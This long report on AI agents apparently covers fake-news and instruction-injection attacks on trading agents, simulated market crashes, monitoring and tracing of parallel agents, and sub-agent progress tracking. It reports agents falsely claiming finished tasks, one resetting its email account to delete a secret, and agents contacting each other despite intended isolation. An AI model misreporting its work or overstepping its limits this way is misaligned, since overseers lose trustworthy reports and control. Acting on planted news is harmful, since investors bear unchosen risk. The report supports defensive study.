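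*AutoRedTrader* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent that had a memory of earlier events and traded on Bitcoin data. In the most damaging setting, 69% of the news items the agent retrieved were false, and 26.67% of its decisions differed from those it made with genuine news. The second figure counts every changed decision, whether or not it lost money. Liu and colleagues also report that the agent became more robust when it could compare the news with past price movements.

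The largest of the three, *Fake News, Real Crashes* (Wang and Saxena, 2026), tested about 10,000 decisions on 15 US stocks. Its main agent used GPT-4o-mini, a small, inexpensive older model. False news changed 62% of the agent's decisions, while messages that tried to give it new instructions changed 14%. When Wang and Saxena repeated 150 decisions without false news, none changed, so random variation doesn't explain the result. The rate for false news ranged from 34% for Microsoft to 87% for Amazon, and two of the false items changed the decision on every stock in every repetition.

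Using a stronger model helped only partly. In a smaller test with five of the most effective false items, GPT-4o-mini changed 65% of its decisions, GPT-4o 44% and GPT-5, a reasoning model, 45%. In another test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed none of its decisions when a label marked the false item as adversarial, but 46% when the item looked like an ordinary headline. Three other models from OpenAI and Google changed between 60% and 72% of their decisions when the item looked like an ordinary headline. Tests that label their false items can therefore make a cautious model seem unaffected by false news.

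The way agents worked together made a bigger difference. Wang and Saxena compared four arrangements on eight stocks, each ending with the same trading instructions:

| Arrangement | Decisions changed by false news |
|---|---|
| One agent | 75% |
| A news analyst reports to a risk reviewer, who reports to the trader | 28% |
| Three analysts report to an agent that combines their views for the trader | 9% |
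| Three analysts debate for two rounds, then the trader decides | 74% |

The debate failed because all three analysts had read the same false item, and two rounds of discussion turned it into an apparent consensus. This is the shared error from the calculation above. In the best-performing arrangement, the false story still reached the intermediate agents, but the trader received a cautious summary and usually didn't act on the story.

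Some of that caution could also make the agent slower to act on true reports. Without false news, the best arrangement traded on one stock in eight, the same as the single agent, so it wasn't avoiding trades altogether. But that is too few trades to show how it would respond to real breaking news.

The effect on investors' money was mixed. In a replay of two months of prices for six stocks, with $10,000 of the investor's own money and $10,000 borrowed, repeated false bad news left accounts an average of $309 worse off than without it. Repeated false good news left them $1,309 better off, because prices were rising and one stock added $4,904. However, it also increased the largest fall from a peak by an average of 7.9 percentage points. When an agent buys on a false report, the investor takes on a risk that nobody chose, even if the trade makes money.

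### When hundreds of agents sell at once

Regulators are more concerned about many agents acting alike than about losses of a few hundred dollars per account, which wouldn't threaten a market. Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, spoke in 2026 about AI agents in markets. According to Wang and Saxena's summary, the Bank warned that autonomous AI agents could trigger a market meltdown.

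In April 2025, the Bank's *Financial Stability in Focus: Artificial Intelligence in the Financial System* had already explained how shared models could contribute to this. If many firms rely on similar models and data, they may build up similar positions and then sell together when markets are under stress, which would make the fall worse. This argument is a reason for concern, but it doesn't include an estimate of how many agents would be needed to cause such an effect.

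Wang and Saxena address this question with a simulation in their review. They first gave three recent models, GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash, 300 shares in a company and an unconfirmed report of bad news about it. DeepSeek and Gemini sold every time and Luna sold 77% of the time. When they sold, the models nearly always sold all their shares. Wang and Saxena then simulated a market in a single stock worth $100, with traders who buy when the price falls below that value. They added agents that followed the models' measured behavior and made a decision every four minutes.

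One false headline lowered the price by only 0.1% when the market contained no agents. With 100 agents that behaved like DeepSeek, 2% of runs had a crash, which Wang and Saxena define as a fall of at least 5%. The share of runs that crashed rose to 30% with 150 agents, 92% with 200, and 100% with 300 or more. Results were similar with the other two models.

Much of the price drop came from how quickly the agents sold. In a separate run without agents, a program that sold 120,000 shares over ten minutes lowered the price by 2.6%. The 400 agents together held the same number of shares but sold nearly all of them within four minutes, and the price fell by almost 10% because the other traders couldn't buy fast enough.

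The number of agents needed for a crash changed a great deal with the assumptions, as these results for the DeepSeek agents show:

| Change to the simulation | Runs that crashed, 200 agents | Runs that crashed, 400 agents |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | 100% |
| Twice as many traders who buy below true value | 0% | 100% |
| Headline reaches only half the agents | 0% | 100% |
| Agents follow five different investing styles | 4% | 100% |
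| The three models mixed in equal numbers | 92% | 100% |
| Agents decide at different intervals, from one to ten minutes | 0% | 13% |

Different investing styles helped much more than different models, at least with 200 agents, because some styles led agents to hold their shares. Mixing models did little because all three usually sold in response to the headline. Different decision intervals helped most because they spread the orders out, but with 600 agents, 97% of runs still crashed.

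Requiring a second source before an agent acts prevented the crash when only one source carried the false headline. When the check failed for half of 400 agents, the crash still happened in 88% of runs. The check could fail this way when one outlet copies another, as Reuters did with CNBC in 2025.

Agents that react alike can also do harm when the news is true. In one version, the company's real value fell by 8%, and 400 agents pushed the price 9.6% to 11.1% below the new value before it recovered. The agents were right that the shares had lost value, but many sold at prices far below the new value.

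### How far these results apply to real markets

A small investor's agent barely moves prices, and even a hundred such agents would have little effect on a large company's shares. Wang and Saxena chose a market about as deep as a thinly traded stock's. In a market ten times deeper, a crash took about ten times as many agents, or roughly 3,000. They report that the US broker Robinhood had more than 150,000 accounts with trading agents by September 2026, so 3,000 would be about 2% of its total. But those agents would also have to hold the same stock, use models that react alike and act within a few minutes of one another. This seems unlikely for a large company, but more plausible for a small one that is popular with retail investors.

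The experiments also differ in whether prices can react. TradeTrap and *Fake News, Real Crashes* replay historical prices, which stay the same whatever the agent does. That is reasonable for an account with a few thousand dollars, but the results can't show what happens when many agents sell together. In the simulated market, prices do react, but according to rules that Wang and Saxena chose. For example, some of the simulated traders always know the true value and keep buying below it. Real buyers might step in sooner, or withdraw as many did in the flash crash. The simulation shows that a few hundred agents could be enough under some conditions, but it doesn't estimate the number for any real stock.

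Another reason for doubt is that language models often choose the cautious option. Luna never traded on price changes alone. When Wang and Saxena replayed the Associated Press hoax and a 2023 hoax about an explosion at the Pentagon, Luna held its shares in 318 of 324 decisions and usually said that the report needed confirmation. In *Fake News, Real Crashes*, telling the agent to trade conservatively reduced the share of changed decisions from 70% to 28%. On three stocks that the agent would otherwise have left alone, the same instruction reduced the share to zero.

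But caution can also lead an agent to trade. If the agent already owns shares, selling after bad news may look like the safe choice, and this selling causes the crash in the simulation. The conservative setting also made little difference on two stocks that the agent had been about to buy, where false news still changed 70% of decisions. Even Luna sold its whole position in every replay of a fake press release from 2000 about the technology company Emulex.

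Some apparent caution may also come from recognizing a known hoax. When the replayed Associated Press tweet named Barack Obama, Gemini sold in only 28% of decisions, and most of its other answers identified the 2013 hack or called the report a hoax. When the tweet said "the President" instead, Gemini sold in 96% of decisions, so a model that recognizes a famous hoax may still act on a new one.

Wang and Saxena found no study that measures how far one compromised AI trading agent moves a market in which other AI agents also trade. Researchers have simulated markets and run experiments that mislead individual agents, but according to their review, nobody has combined a shared market, a mixed population of agents and a known proportion of compromised ones. Their own simulation doesn't measure this effect either, because every agent in it acts on its own measured judgment and no attacker controls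 any of them.

The usual tests also measure only how often the attacked agent changes its decision, not the losses of people who trade at the distorted price or the number of later decisions that rely on the same false report. In the thought experiment, such a test would count the trading task's sale of the shares but not the harm to everyone who read the article.

Their review also covers published designs, and companies disclose little about the safety of the agents they sell. It is also not known how often different models are misled by the same false report. Wang and Saxena suggest measuring this for pairs of models, so that a firm could judge whether a second model is worth paying for as a check on the first.

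## Recording what parallel actions did and in what order

A firm can usually find out only from its records that an agent traded on a price its own article had moved, or that ten agents misread the same report. Ordinary records often lack the detail needed to show this. They may list every article and order but omit which price the agent had read, which task placed the order, or which of two overlapping actions took effect first.

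### Observability, logging and monitoring

Observability is how well someone can work out the state of a running system from its records. The engineer Rudolf Kalman introduced the term in control theory around 1960. One way to test for it is to ask whether two different histories would leave the same records. If they would, nobody can tell from the records which one happened.

A firm can do plenty of logging (keeping records) and monitoring (watching a system for trouble) and still have poor observability. Suppose the news task in the thought experiment logs the full text of every article but not the prices it reads. The log would grow by thousands of words a day, but nobody could use it to find out whether a price rise had influenced the next article.

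Monitoring doesn't require stored logs. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) compares it to a messaging app's filter, which can delete a harmful message instantly whether or not the company stores chats.

Agents are in one way easier to observe than human employees, because developers can make them record their activities automatically. But *Governing AI Agents* (2025) points out that they work at a speed and scale that traditional monitoring can't handle.

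### Why sorting by time isn't enough

The obvious way to reconstruct a parallel run is to put all the records in one list and sort them by clock time. This can go wrong because the clocks on different computers disagree. Suppose the news task's clock runs two seconds fast:

| Event | True time | Logged time |
|---|---|---|
| A: The news task publishes an article | 10:00:01 | 10:00:03 |
| B: The trading task reads the article | 10:00:02 | 10:00:02 |
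| C: The news task opens another company's report | 10:00:03 | 10:00:05 |

In the sorted list, the trading task appears to read the article before it exists. Perfect clocks would fix this, but a single timestamp can still leave the sequence unclear because actions take time. If an order runs from 10:00:00 to 10:00:04 and the price changes at 10:00:02, a log with only one time for the order doesn't show which price the exchange used.

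In *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System* (1978), the computer scientist Leslie Lamport defined an order that doesn't depend on clocks. Event A "happened before" event B, written $A \to B$, in any of these cases:

- A and B belong to the same process, and A came first.
- A is the sending of a message, and B is its receipt.
- A chain of such steps leads from A to B.

In the example, $A \to B$ because the trading task reads what the news task published, and $A \to C$ because the news task did A before C. B and C have no order, so neither can have influenced the other. Lamport calls such events concurrent even if they happen hours apart, so the term does not mean overlapping in time here.

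Programs can record this order with counters. Each task counts its own events and keeps the latest count it has received from every other task. After A, the counts are (1, 0), with the news task's count first. The article carries these counts, so B gets (1, 1), while C gets (2, 0). One event happened before another if none of its counts is higher and at least one is lower. So A comes before B and C, but B and C remain unordered. Lamport's version used a single number, and other researchers added the list of counts in the 1980s. An agent that makes several tool calls at once would need a separate count for each call, since the calls have no order among themselves.

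The method fails when one action influences another through something outside the system. Lamport gives the example of a person who starts a job on one computer and then phones a friend, who starts a job on another. The call connects the two jobs, but neither computer records it. In the thought experiment, the article can similarly influence the trading task through the market, by moving a price that the task reads. If the task never opens the article itself, the firm's records contain no message connecting the article to the order.

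Agents can also have connections that their developers didn't plan. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents were in contact with one another, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them.

Lamport suggests either adding the missing link to the records or using clocks that agree closely enough. If two clocks differ by at most $\varepsilon$ and any influence takes at least $\mu$ to travel, sorting by time never puts an effect before its cause as long as $\varepsilon < \mu$. People need several seconds to read an article and buy, so clocks that agree to within a second are good enough for them. Trading programs can react within milliseconds, so the clocks would have to agree much more closely. Even the right order doesn't prove that the article moved the price.

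### States that could have held together

A monitor often needs to know the state of several services at once, but it can't read them all at the same instant. Suppose the firm has $10,000 in cash and no shares, and the trading task buys shares for $4,000. If the monitor reads the cash balance before the purchase and the shareholding after it, the firm appears to have $14,000 instead of $10,000.

In *Distributed Snapshots* (1985), K. Mani Chandy and Lamport showed how to avoid this. A snapshot is consistent if, for every event it includes, it also includes everything that happened before that event. The $14,000 snapshot is inconsistent because it includes the arrival of the shares but not the payment for them. A snapshot with $6,000 in cash and no shares would be consistent if it also showed the $4,000 payment in transit.

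Their method works as follows:

1. One process records its own state and immediately sends a marker along each of its outgoing connections.
2. Any process that receives a marker for the first time records its own state and sends markers along its own connections.
3. If a message reaches a process after it has recorded its state but before the marker on that connection arrives, the process records the message as having been on its way.

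Agents can keep working while a snapshot is taken, but every connection has to deliver its messages in order and without losing any. The snapshot may show a combination of states that never existed at any one moment, though it could have. This is enough to detect a condition that lasts once it begins, such as a deadlock. But a snapshot can miss a temporary condition, such as a firm holding an undisclosed stake in a company for only an hour while the firm's article about that company is online. To detect that, the firm needs the full sequence of events.

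An exchange also won't pass on a trader's markers, so the firm has to record the version or time of each value it reads from outside services and work out afterwards which values belong together.

### What a useful trace contains

A trace is a linked record of the actions in a run, with their times, inputs, results and causes. For a share purchase in the thought experiment, it might contain the following:

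| What to record | Example | What it helps to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Task and agent | Trading task, started by the main agent | Who acted, and on whose instructions |
| Cause | A rise in the share price | Why the agent acted |
| Start and end | 10:07:02 to 10:07:03 | Which other actions overlapped with it |
| Values read, with versions | $20.60, the exchange's price at 10:06:00 | Whether the agent relied on a stale read |
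| Writes | Holding goes from 0 to 500 shares | What changed |
| Reversal | The firm can sell, but perhaps at a lower price | What the firm can still undo |

Khan's S-Bus, which checks agents' work by comparing version numbers, shows why those numbers are worth recording. In one experiment, four agents planned data systems together. When S-Bus detected outdated reads but didn't block them, 590 of 639 saves relied on an old version of something. When it rejected such saves and made the agents retry, none of the 638 saves it checked relied on an old version.

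The rate was so high because the agents kept changing things the others were reading. Khan didn't measure whether the resulting plans were any worse, but without the version numbers, all 590 would have looked like ordinary saves.

### What the OpenTelemetry conventions cover

OpenTelemetry is an open project that standardizes how programs record their activity. Its traces consist of "spans", each describing one operation. OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call* shows a trace in which an agent's span contains a span for each model call and each tool call. The project's conventions for AI agents set the field names in these spans so that one monitoring tool can read records from many products.

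OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* includes fields that identify the agent by name, ID and version, as well as the model and the conversation. But none of the required or recommended fields for creating or calling an agent records which version of a value the agent read, or whether an action is reversible. Developers can add such fields themselves, but other companies' tools won't be able to interpret them.

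To protect sensitive data, programs also don't record prompts or tool inputs unless the user turns this on. A default trace of the share purchase would show that an ordering tool ran for one second, but not which shares it bought or at what price.

The conventions may also still change. OpenTelemetry labels them "Development", and according to Datadog's *OpenTelemetry News* (2026), it moved them to a separate repository in June so that they could develop at their own pace. That repository had no official release as of 21 August, according to Wang's *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (2026). OpenTelemetry tells developers of older tools not to switch to the new field names by default, so two agents in the same firm could record the same fact under different names. A monitor that looked for only one name would miss the other agent's records without reporting an error.

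Support in products is uneven too. Visual Studio Code's Copilot exports traces, Claude Code's trace support is in beta, and OpenTelemetry lists only log events and metrics for Codex. A new option in OpenTelemetry's general specification, described by Datadog, should help with parallel tasks by attaching a label, such as the task's name, to everything a program records while it works on that task. Developers still have to build this option into the software that produces the records.

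### Two ordinary logs and one suspicious trade

Suppose the market agent publishes a favorable article, readers push up the price, and the trading task buys. The firm's two logs, joined by company and time, contain these entries:

| Time | Log | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | Publishing | Article about the company goes online; share price $20.00 |
| 10:06 | Trading | Reads a share price of $20.60 |
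| 10:07 | Trading | Buys 500 shares because the price is rising |

Viewed separately, the publishing log shows an ordinary article and the trading log shows a modest purchase after a price rise. Only the joined log shows that the agent bought because of a rise that followed its own article. To join the logs, the firm needs a shared identifier for the company whose stock the agent bought, since one log may use the company's name and the other its stock symbol.

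A monitor could look for this pattern automatically. Let $s$ be the time of publication and $p_s$ the price at that time. Let $r$ be the time at which the trading task read the price behind its order, and $p_r$ that price. The monitor flags the order if

$$0 < r-s \le W \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{|p_r-p_s|}{p_s} \ge \theta$$

Here $W$ is how long the monitor keeps watching after an article is published, and $\theta$ is the smallest price change that can trigger a flag. With $W$ set to one hour and $\theta$ to 1%, the monitor would flag this purchase, because the agent read the price six minutes after publication and the price had risen by 3%. The rule uses the time the agent read the price, not the time it placed the order, because an agent may place an order after publication using a price it read before, which may be stale but can't have been affected by the article.

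The rule would also flag some innocent trades. Suppose the company makes medicines, and at 10:03 a regulator approves its new drug. The approval causes the whole rise, and the trading task buys because it has read about the approval. The times and prices are the same as before, so the monitor flags the order. To tell the two cases apart, the monitor would need a record of the approval and of the trading task reading about it. Even then, both the article and the approval might have contributed to the rise.

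The rule also misses some harmful trades. An article about a car manufacturer can move the share price of a company that supplies its batteries, but a monitor that joins the logs by company wouldn't connect the article to a trade in the supplier's shares.

### Who keeps the records and who watches

The firm can join these logs because it runs both tasks. The exchange sees only the orders, and the publishing platform sees only the articles. Chan and colleagues make the same distinction between the deployer, the organization that runs an agent and can see everything it takes in and puts out, and the providers of outside tools, who see only what passes through their own service. They examine three kinds of measures that would let more people see what agents do:

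- **Agent identifiers** are labels on an agent's outputs, such as its orders. A label can say only that an AI agent was involved, or it can identify a particular agent and link to an "agent card" that lists its goals, its permissions and the people responsible for it. If the article and the order carried the same identifier, a regulator could match them.
- **Real-time monitoring** checks activity as it happens, if necessary across several agents at once. It could, for example, pause a large payment until the user confirms it. It works best for clear rules, because the monitor has to decide immediately.
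- **Activity logs** keep some of an agent's inputs and outputs for later investigation. Deployers may need to keep them long after the agent has stopped, because some harms take time to appear.

There is a precedent in finance. US regulators collect identifying information about large futures traders so that they can combine each trader's activity across accounts and brokers. Chan and colleagues suggest that agents involved in trading may need monitoring at least as strict as that for human traders. But they present all these measures as options that need more research. People who run downloadable models on their own computers could also avoid the measures.

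Records can also miss sub-agents. In 2024, Chan and colleagues wrote that there were no methods for determining when an agent had created a sub-agent. Sub-agents are easy to detect if the firm's own program starts them, because the program can log each one, but harder to detect if an agent starts them through an outside service.

Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* focuses on which agents most need real-time failure detection, meaning automated systems that monitor an agent as it acts, flag anomalies, and either stop the agent or alert a person. The need depends on the stakes of the agent's actions, whether anyone can reverse them, and the agent's "affordances", such as a lasting memory or the freedom to choose its own tools.

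The market agent would rank high on all three criteria. It trades with the firm's money, it can't take back an order or a published story, and it chooses its own tools. But applying the criteria to one task at a time could mislead. Partnership on AI's examples of low-stakes work include writing website text, and a firm might classify a routine company profile the same way. The profile's stakes are much higher if another task has just bought the company's shares. Partnership on AI recommends checks before actions, during them and across steps. A firm would also need checks across tasks to catch their joint effects.

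### Privacy and cost

If agents do much of people's work, records of what the agents did are also records of what those people did. Chan and colleagues warn that governments or deployers could use these records for surveillance, and that logs may count as personal data under laws such as the EU's GDPR. Many business customers don't want their prompts stored, and some cloud providers already offer not to log them as long as automated systems can check for abuse. Even then, some data may be stored. Chan and colleagues report that Google's no-logging option kept logs for 72 hours.

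They suggest collecting more data only where the risk is higher, and giving each person access to only the records and detail they need. This could work quite well for the market agent. The monitoring rule uses only the company, the times, the prices and the identity of the tasks, and it has to track each article for only an hour. The firm wouldn't have to store any prompts. But someone who later investigates a different problem, such as why the news task misread a report, may not have the necessary records.

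Monitoring can also add costs comparable to those of running the agents, according to Partnership on AI. The consultancy Rubin Lake's guide, *OpenTelemetry for GenAI Observability*, advises firms to decide early how long to keep traces and whether to keep only a sample. Sampling saves money but makes joint effects especially hard to find. If a firm keeps a random 10% of the records from each task, it will have both the article and the order that followed it only 1% of the time. It would do better to keep a short record of every write and sample only the long prompts and results.

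False alarms take up people's time too. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the trading task places 400 orders a day and that two of them follow a price move caused by the firm's own articles. If the monitor catches both but also flags 5% of the rest, someone has to review about 22 orders a day. Partnership on AI warns that a poorly calibrated monitor may overwhelm people with alerts or miss critical failures. Raising $\theta$ would reduce alerts, but the monitor would also miss more real cases.

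### Why not just ask the agent?

Agents are unreliable at reporting what they read, why they acted and whether they succeeded, although relying on their reports would take far fewer resources.

Khan asked GPT-4o-mini to list at each step which shared items it had used. Judges then checked 400 step-item pairs. Two language-model judges rejected 32% of the model's claims to have used an item, and a human judge rejected 49%. These figures don't show how often the model failed to list an item it had used. The judges had to infer use from the text, which was often difficult. The human and the main AI judge both gave a clear yes or no on only 93 of the 400 pairs, though they agreed on nearly all of those.

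When a task lists the data it relied on, listing too much is safer than listing too little for a check on stale reads, because it causes unnecessary retries rather than missed conflicts. In an investigation, however, listing too much can lead investigators to the wrong cause. For example, the trading task might list the company's report as the basis for its trade when it had followed the price.

Agents can also be wrong about what they have done. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues had twenty researchers spend two weeks in February 2026 interacting with agents and trying to make them fail. The agents had email accounts, a chat server and almost unlimited control of their own virtual computers. Several times, an agent reported that it had completed a task when the state of the system showed otherwise.

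In one case, a researcher who was not the agent's owner asked it to delete an email that contained a secret. The agent had no tool for deleting emails, so with her approval it reset its local email account and announced that the reset was complete. It lost access to its mail and had not properly checked that the secret was gone. Shapira and colleagues wanted to show that such failures happen and did not try to measure how often. They also gave the agents more freedom than the software's security advice recommends.

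A firm can avoid much of this problem by taking its records from the tools and services that carry out the actions. For example, the exchange's confirmation is better evidence of a purchase than the trading task's summary. The confirmation doesn't show why the agent placed the order, but the test for feedback loops can help with that too. If the agent buys just as often when the firm hides the price rise from it, the rise probably wasn't the reason.

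## Tracking whether each task is progressing

Records help a firm understand a run afterwards, but the firm also needs to know during the run whether each task is progressing. When twenty sub-agents work at once, nobody reads everything they write, so a task that has gone wrong can use up all the time set aside for it.

### Progress, activity and claims of completion

Suppose the main agent in the thought experiment gives a sub-agent until 5 p.m. to correct the profit figures in 40 company profiles on the firm's website. By 3 p.m. the sub-agent has made 300 tool calls and reports that it is nearly done. To find out how many profiles are right, someone or something still has to compare them with the companies' annual reports, because a sub-agent can make many tool calls and report that it is nearly done while figures are still wrong.

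Progress is movement toward a result that someone can check. If the result has to pass $m$ checks and passes $k(t)$ of them at time $t$, progress is $k(t)/m$. Here, progress is the share of the 40 profiles whose figures match the reports. The 300 tool calls show only that the agent has been active. Its claim to be "nearly done" can be false, as such claims were several times in the experiments by Shapira and colleagues.

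The checks have to be fine enough to detect partial work. A program that doesn't build yet passes no tests, however close it is to working, so a plan also needs smaller checks, such as whether each file exists. Some tasks never finish, such as the trading task, which runs all day. A better measure for it is the share of duties due so far that the agent carried out on time.

Systems that track progress combine some of these parts:

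- a written plan that names an owner for each part of the job;
- a progress record, which a person or program reviews at intervals;
- a sign of life, such as new output, from each running task;
- deadlines by which tasks must hand over their work, finished or not;
- joins, where the main agent collects the parts, combines them and tests the whole.

### Magentic-One's two ledgers

*Magentic-One* (Fourney, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) describes an early Microsoft design with most of these parts. A main agent, the Orchestrator, directs four others. One browses the web, one reads files, one writes code and one runs it.

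The Orchestrator keeps a task ledger with the known facts, the facts it still has to look up or work out, its educated guesses, and a plan that assigns steps to agents. Before each step it also fills in a progress ledger by answering five questions:

1. Is the request fully satisfied?
2. Is the team repeating itself?
3. Is the team making progress?
4. Which agent should act next?
5. What should that agent do?

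If the team is repeating itself or making no progress, the Orchestrator adds one to a counter. When the counter exceeds two, the Orchestrator works out what went wrong, revises the task ledger and restarts every agent with an empty context. The run ends when the Orchestrator judges the request complete or reaches a limit on time or attempts.

Fourney and colleagues tested a simpler coordinator that only chose the next agent. On GAIA, a set of questions that require web searches, files and calculations, performance fell by 31%. But it also had no plan and gave the other agents no instructions, so the experiment doesn't isolate the value of tracking progress.

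The Orchestrator is a language model that judges progress from the conversation, and it isn't required to run a test first. It also calls its agents one at a time, as *Optimizing Sequential Multi-Step Tasks with Parallel LLM Agents* (2025) points out. In a parallel run, a single counter for the whole team could fail to register one stuck sub-agent among nineteen productive ones, so each task would need its own entry and counter.

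*MechMath Agent Team* (2026) describes a system for mathematical research in which every task has an entry with an ID, a description, an owner and a status. Software checks that every pending task has an owner. The fixed fields are meant to stop agents from inventing progress in vague language. They rule out a status like "nearly done", but an agent could still falsely enter "done" unless a test sets the status.

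*MegaAgent* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a system in which each agent keeps a checklist and a supervising agent compares the group's results with the original requirements. The supervisor sends back programs that don't run, and tries to recruit another agent if one refuses a task. But a program that runs can still be wrong, and the comparison with the requirements again depends on a language model's judgment.

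### What Claude Code tracks

Anthropic's *Orchestrate subagents at scale with dynamic workflows* describes a feature of Claude Code in which Claude writes a script that can start hundreds of sub-agents. A progress view shows the phases of the run and, for each agent, its recent tool calls, token use and result. The list of runs shows how many agents have finished, but this count doesn't measure whether their results are correct. According to Anthropic's *Introducing dynamic workflows in Claude Code*, workflows check results before combining them.

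If an agent produces no output for long enough, Claude Code restarts it from its original prompt, up to five times. Time the agent spends waiting for its own tools doesn't count, so a slow test won't trigger a restart. This check misses an agent that keeps writing useless text. A restarted agent doesn't receive the transcript of the previous attempt, so it may get stuck in the same place.

If an agent in a parallel batch fails permanently, the run continues with an empty entry in place of its result. Anthropic's sample script then drops the empty entries. This may be acceptable in a search for bugs across 500 files, but when each agent builds one part of a program, a dropped entry means that part is missing. The step that combines the results therefore has to compare them with the plan.

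The scripts also can't read the clock, so they can't calculate on their own how much time is left before a deadline. Anthropic blocks clock access so that a relaunched script repeats the same calls. One of Anthropic's example prompts includes a good measure of progress. Under that prompt, Claude is to keep fixing errors until an automatic code check passes or two rounds in a row make no progress.

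Claude Code can also run teams of agents that share a task list. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* still labels these teams experimental and lists task coordination among their known limitations.

### Sub-agents on 354 coding tasks

*When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), the largest test of such systems so far, found that parallel sub-agents often made results worse. It compared Codex running GPT-5.4, Claude Code running Claude Opus 5, and Kimi Code running Kimi K3. Each product attempted 354 tasks twice, once with parallel sub-agents available and once without any sub-agents, for a total of 2,124 runs costing $20,780.

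The table gives the percentage of tasks solved, first with sub-agents and then without them. The last three rows cover all tasks and are calculated from the averages for each benchmark.

| | Codex | Claude Code | Kimi Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified: fix one issue (100 tasks) | 71.0 / 71.0 | 59.0 / 83.0 | 59.0 / 77.0 |
| RepoZero: rewrite software in another language (150) | 40.7 / 40.0 | 26.7 / 42.7 | 38.7 / 37.3 |
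| NL2Repo: build software from a description (26) | 57.7 / 34.6 | 65.4 / 57.7 | 46.2 / 57.7 |
| ProgramBench: rebuild a whole program (50) | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| LoopsBench: long, connected development work (28) | 25.0 / 21.4 | 21.4 / 7.1 | 25.0 / 25.0 |
| All tasks solved | 43.5 / 41.2 | 34.5 / 46.3 | 38.4 / 43.8 |
| Average minutes per task | 10.2 / 9.3 | 40.1 / 31.1 | 23.5 / 21.7 |
| Tokens with sub-agents (without = 1) | 3.31 | 1.41 | 2.36 |

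The overall losses for Claude Code and Kimi Code are statistically significant, but the gain for Codex is not. Sub-agents helped most on the largest jobs. On LoopsBench, they raised the share of tests passed by an average of 4.3 percentage points across the three products, while on RepoZero they lowered it by 8.3 points. However, LoopsBench had only 28 tasks, and Claude Code improved from two solved tasks to six. Li and colleagues didn't repeat the runs on a large scale, so some of the smaller differences could be due to chance.

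Working in parallel usually didn't save time. Of the 366 cases that a product solved both with and without sub-agents, it was faster with them in 102, and at least 20% faster in only 46. Codex used 24.1 million tokens per solved task with sub-agents and 7.7 million without.

The products created an average of 6.7 sub-agents on easy tasks, 7.5 on medium ones and 15.8 on hard ones. The average number active at the busiest moment was 3.7, 4.6 and 6.7, respectively. On hard LoopsBench tasks, Claude Code created 134 sub-agents per task, with about 25 active at the peak. Kimi Code created 67 but had about 37 active at its peak, because it starts them in large batches. Codex kept its groups small, and in 24% of its runs it created sub-agents but never had two active at the same time.

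Sub-agents did help when the main agent combined their work in time. In one NL2Repo task, Kimi Code's main agent wrote the central algorithm while eight sub-agents handled supporting files and checks. It combined all eight results before the final test and finished in 468 seconds, versus 734 without sub-agents. Both versions passed every test.

### How the runs with sub-agents went wrong

Li and colleagues read the records of all 1,062 runs with sub-agents available and found coordination failures in 650 of them. A run could contain several, and they counted 804 instances in total:

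| Kind of failure | Instances | Share of instances | Most common pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared files and merging | 267 | 33.2% | Overwriting a finished piece of work (120) |
| Poor management of running sub-agents | 233 | 29.0% | Stopping a sub-agent before it finishes (128) |
| Poor division of work | 229 | 28.5% | Using up the budget on too many sub-agents (154) |
| Missing or lost information | 75 | 9.3% | Retrying without the findings of earlier attempts (25) |

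These percentages are shares of the 804 instances, not of the runs. Poor management of running sub-agents accounts for 233 instances (29.0%), which occurred in at most 233 runs, or 22% of all runs.

An instance also doesn't mean the task failed. In one case, Claude Code had finished and checked its program, but near the deadline its main agent began a ten-minute wait for a sub-agent it no longer needed. The run ended without a final answer, yet the program passed all 39 tests.

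Locks or separate copies can prevent many conflicts over shared files, but most other failures require better plans and progress checks. In one Kimi Code run, five sub-agents worked on parts of a software package, but none was assigned to write its core, and the package passed no tests. Checking that every part had been assigned would have revealed the gap before work began.

Another Kimi Code run shows that activity can be mistaken for progress. Seventeen sub-agents studied the behavior of a program that highlights log files, while the main agent waited for their reports before writing code. Time ran out while the main agent was still planning, and the result passed 0 of 785 tests. A progress record that counted working features would have stayed at zero throughout.

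A third run, in Claude Code, shows the danger of restarting from the same prompt. The main agent kept relaunching a stalled design job with the same instructions and none of the earlier findings. After four attempts, it still had no main program file at the deadline.

### Twenty sub-agents and a two-hour limit

One Kimi Code run failed even though the main agent had divided the work sensibly. It had 40 minutes to rebuild seqtk, a program for processing biological sequences:

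- By minute 17.5, the main agent had studied the original program and written the shared code. It then gave 22 commands to 20 sub-agents, which all started within 11 seconds.
- It waited for the whole batch, on the assumption that the sub-agents had two hours.
- Two sub-agents reported that they had finished, at minutes 22.3 and 26.7. The main agent kept waiting for the other 18.
- At minute 40 the run ended, and those 18 sub-agents stopped. Five of them had already saved code for their commands without reporting it.

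The program built successfully but lacked several commands, including "seq", and passed 92 of 440 tests. The main agent never reached the integration and final tests it had planned.

A deadline check at minute 17.5 would have caught the mistake before any sub-agent started. Let $D$ be the time at which the run ends, $t$ the current time and $R$ the time reserved for joining and testing. The time limit $L$ for the sub-agents has to satisfy

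$$L \le D - t - R$$

Even if the main agent reserved no time for testing, the sub-agents had 22.5 minutes, not 120. If it had reserved eight minutes, it would have given them 14.5 minutes and collected their work at minute 32.

A review at minute 27.5, ten minutes after launch, would also have revealed a problem, since only two of the 20 sub-agents had reported by then. Checking only that sub-agents were still running would not have helped, because a healthy batch can also have 18 still running. At minute 32, a join could have tried all 22 commands and found the missing ones, leaving eight minutes to write the most important.

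The main agent itself couldn't have done the review at minute 27.5, because Kimi Code makes it wait until the whole batch returns. The surrounding program would have needed a timer, or the main agent would have had to start smaller batches. Codex avoids this problem by delivering each sub-agent's result separately.

Nobody reran the task with an earlier join, so how much it would have helped is unknown. An earlier join can't help if a task is too hard for the model, and Kimi Code averaged 1.7% on ProgramBench with sub-agents and 1.5% without. The 92 passes here, or 21%, were far above that average.

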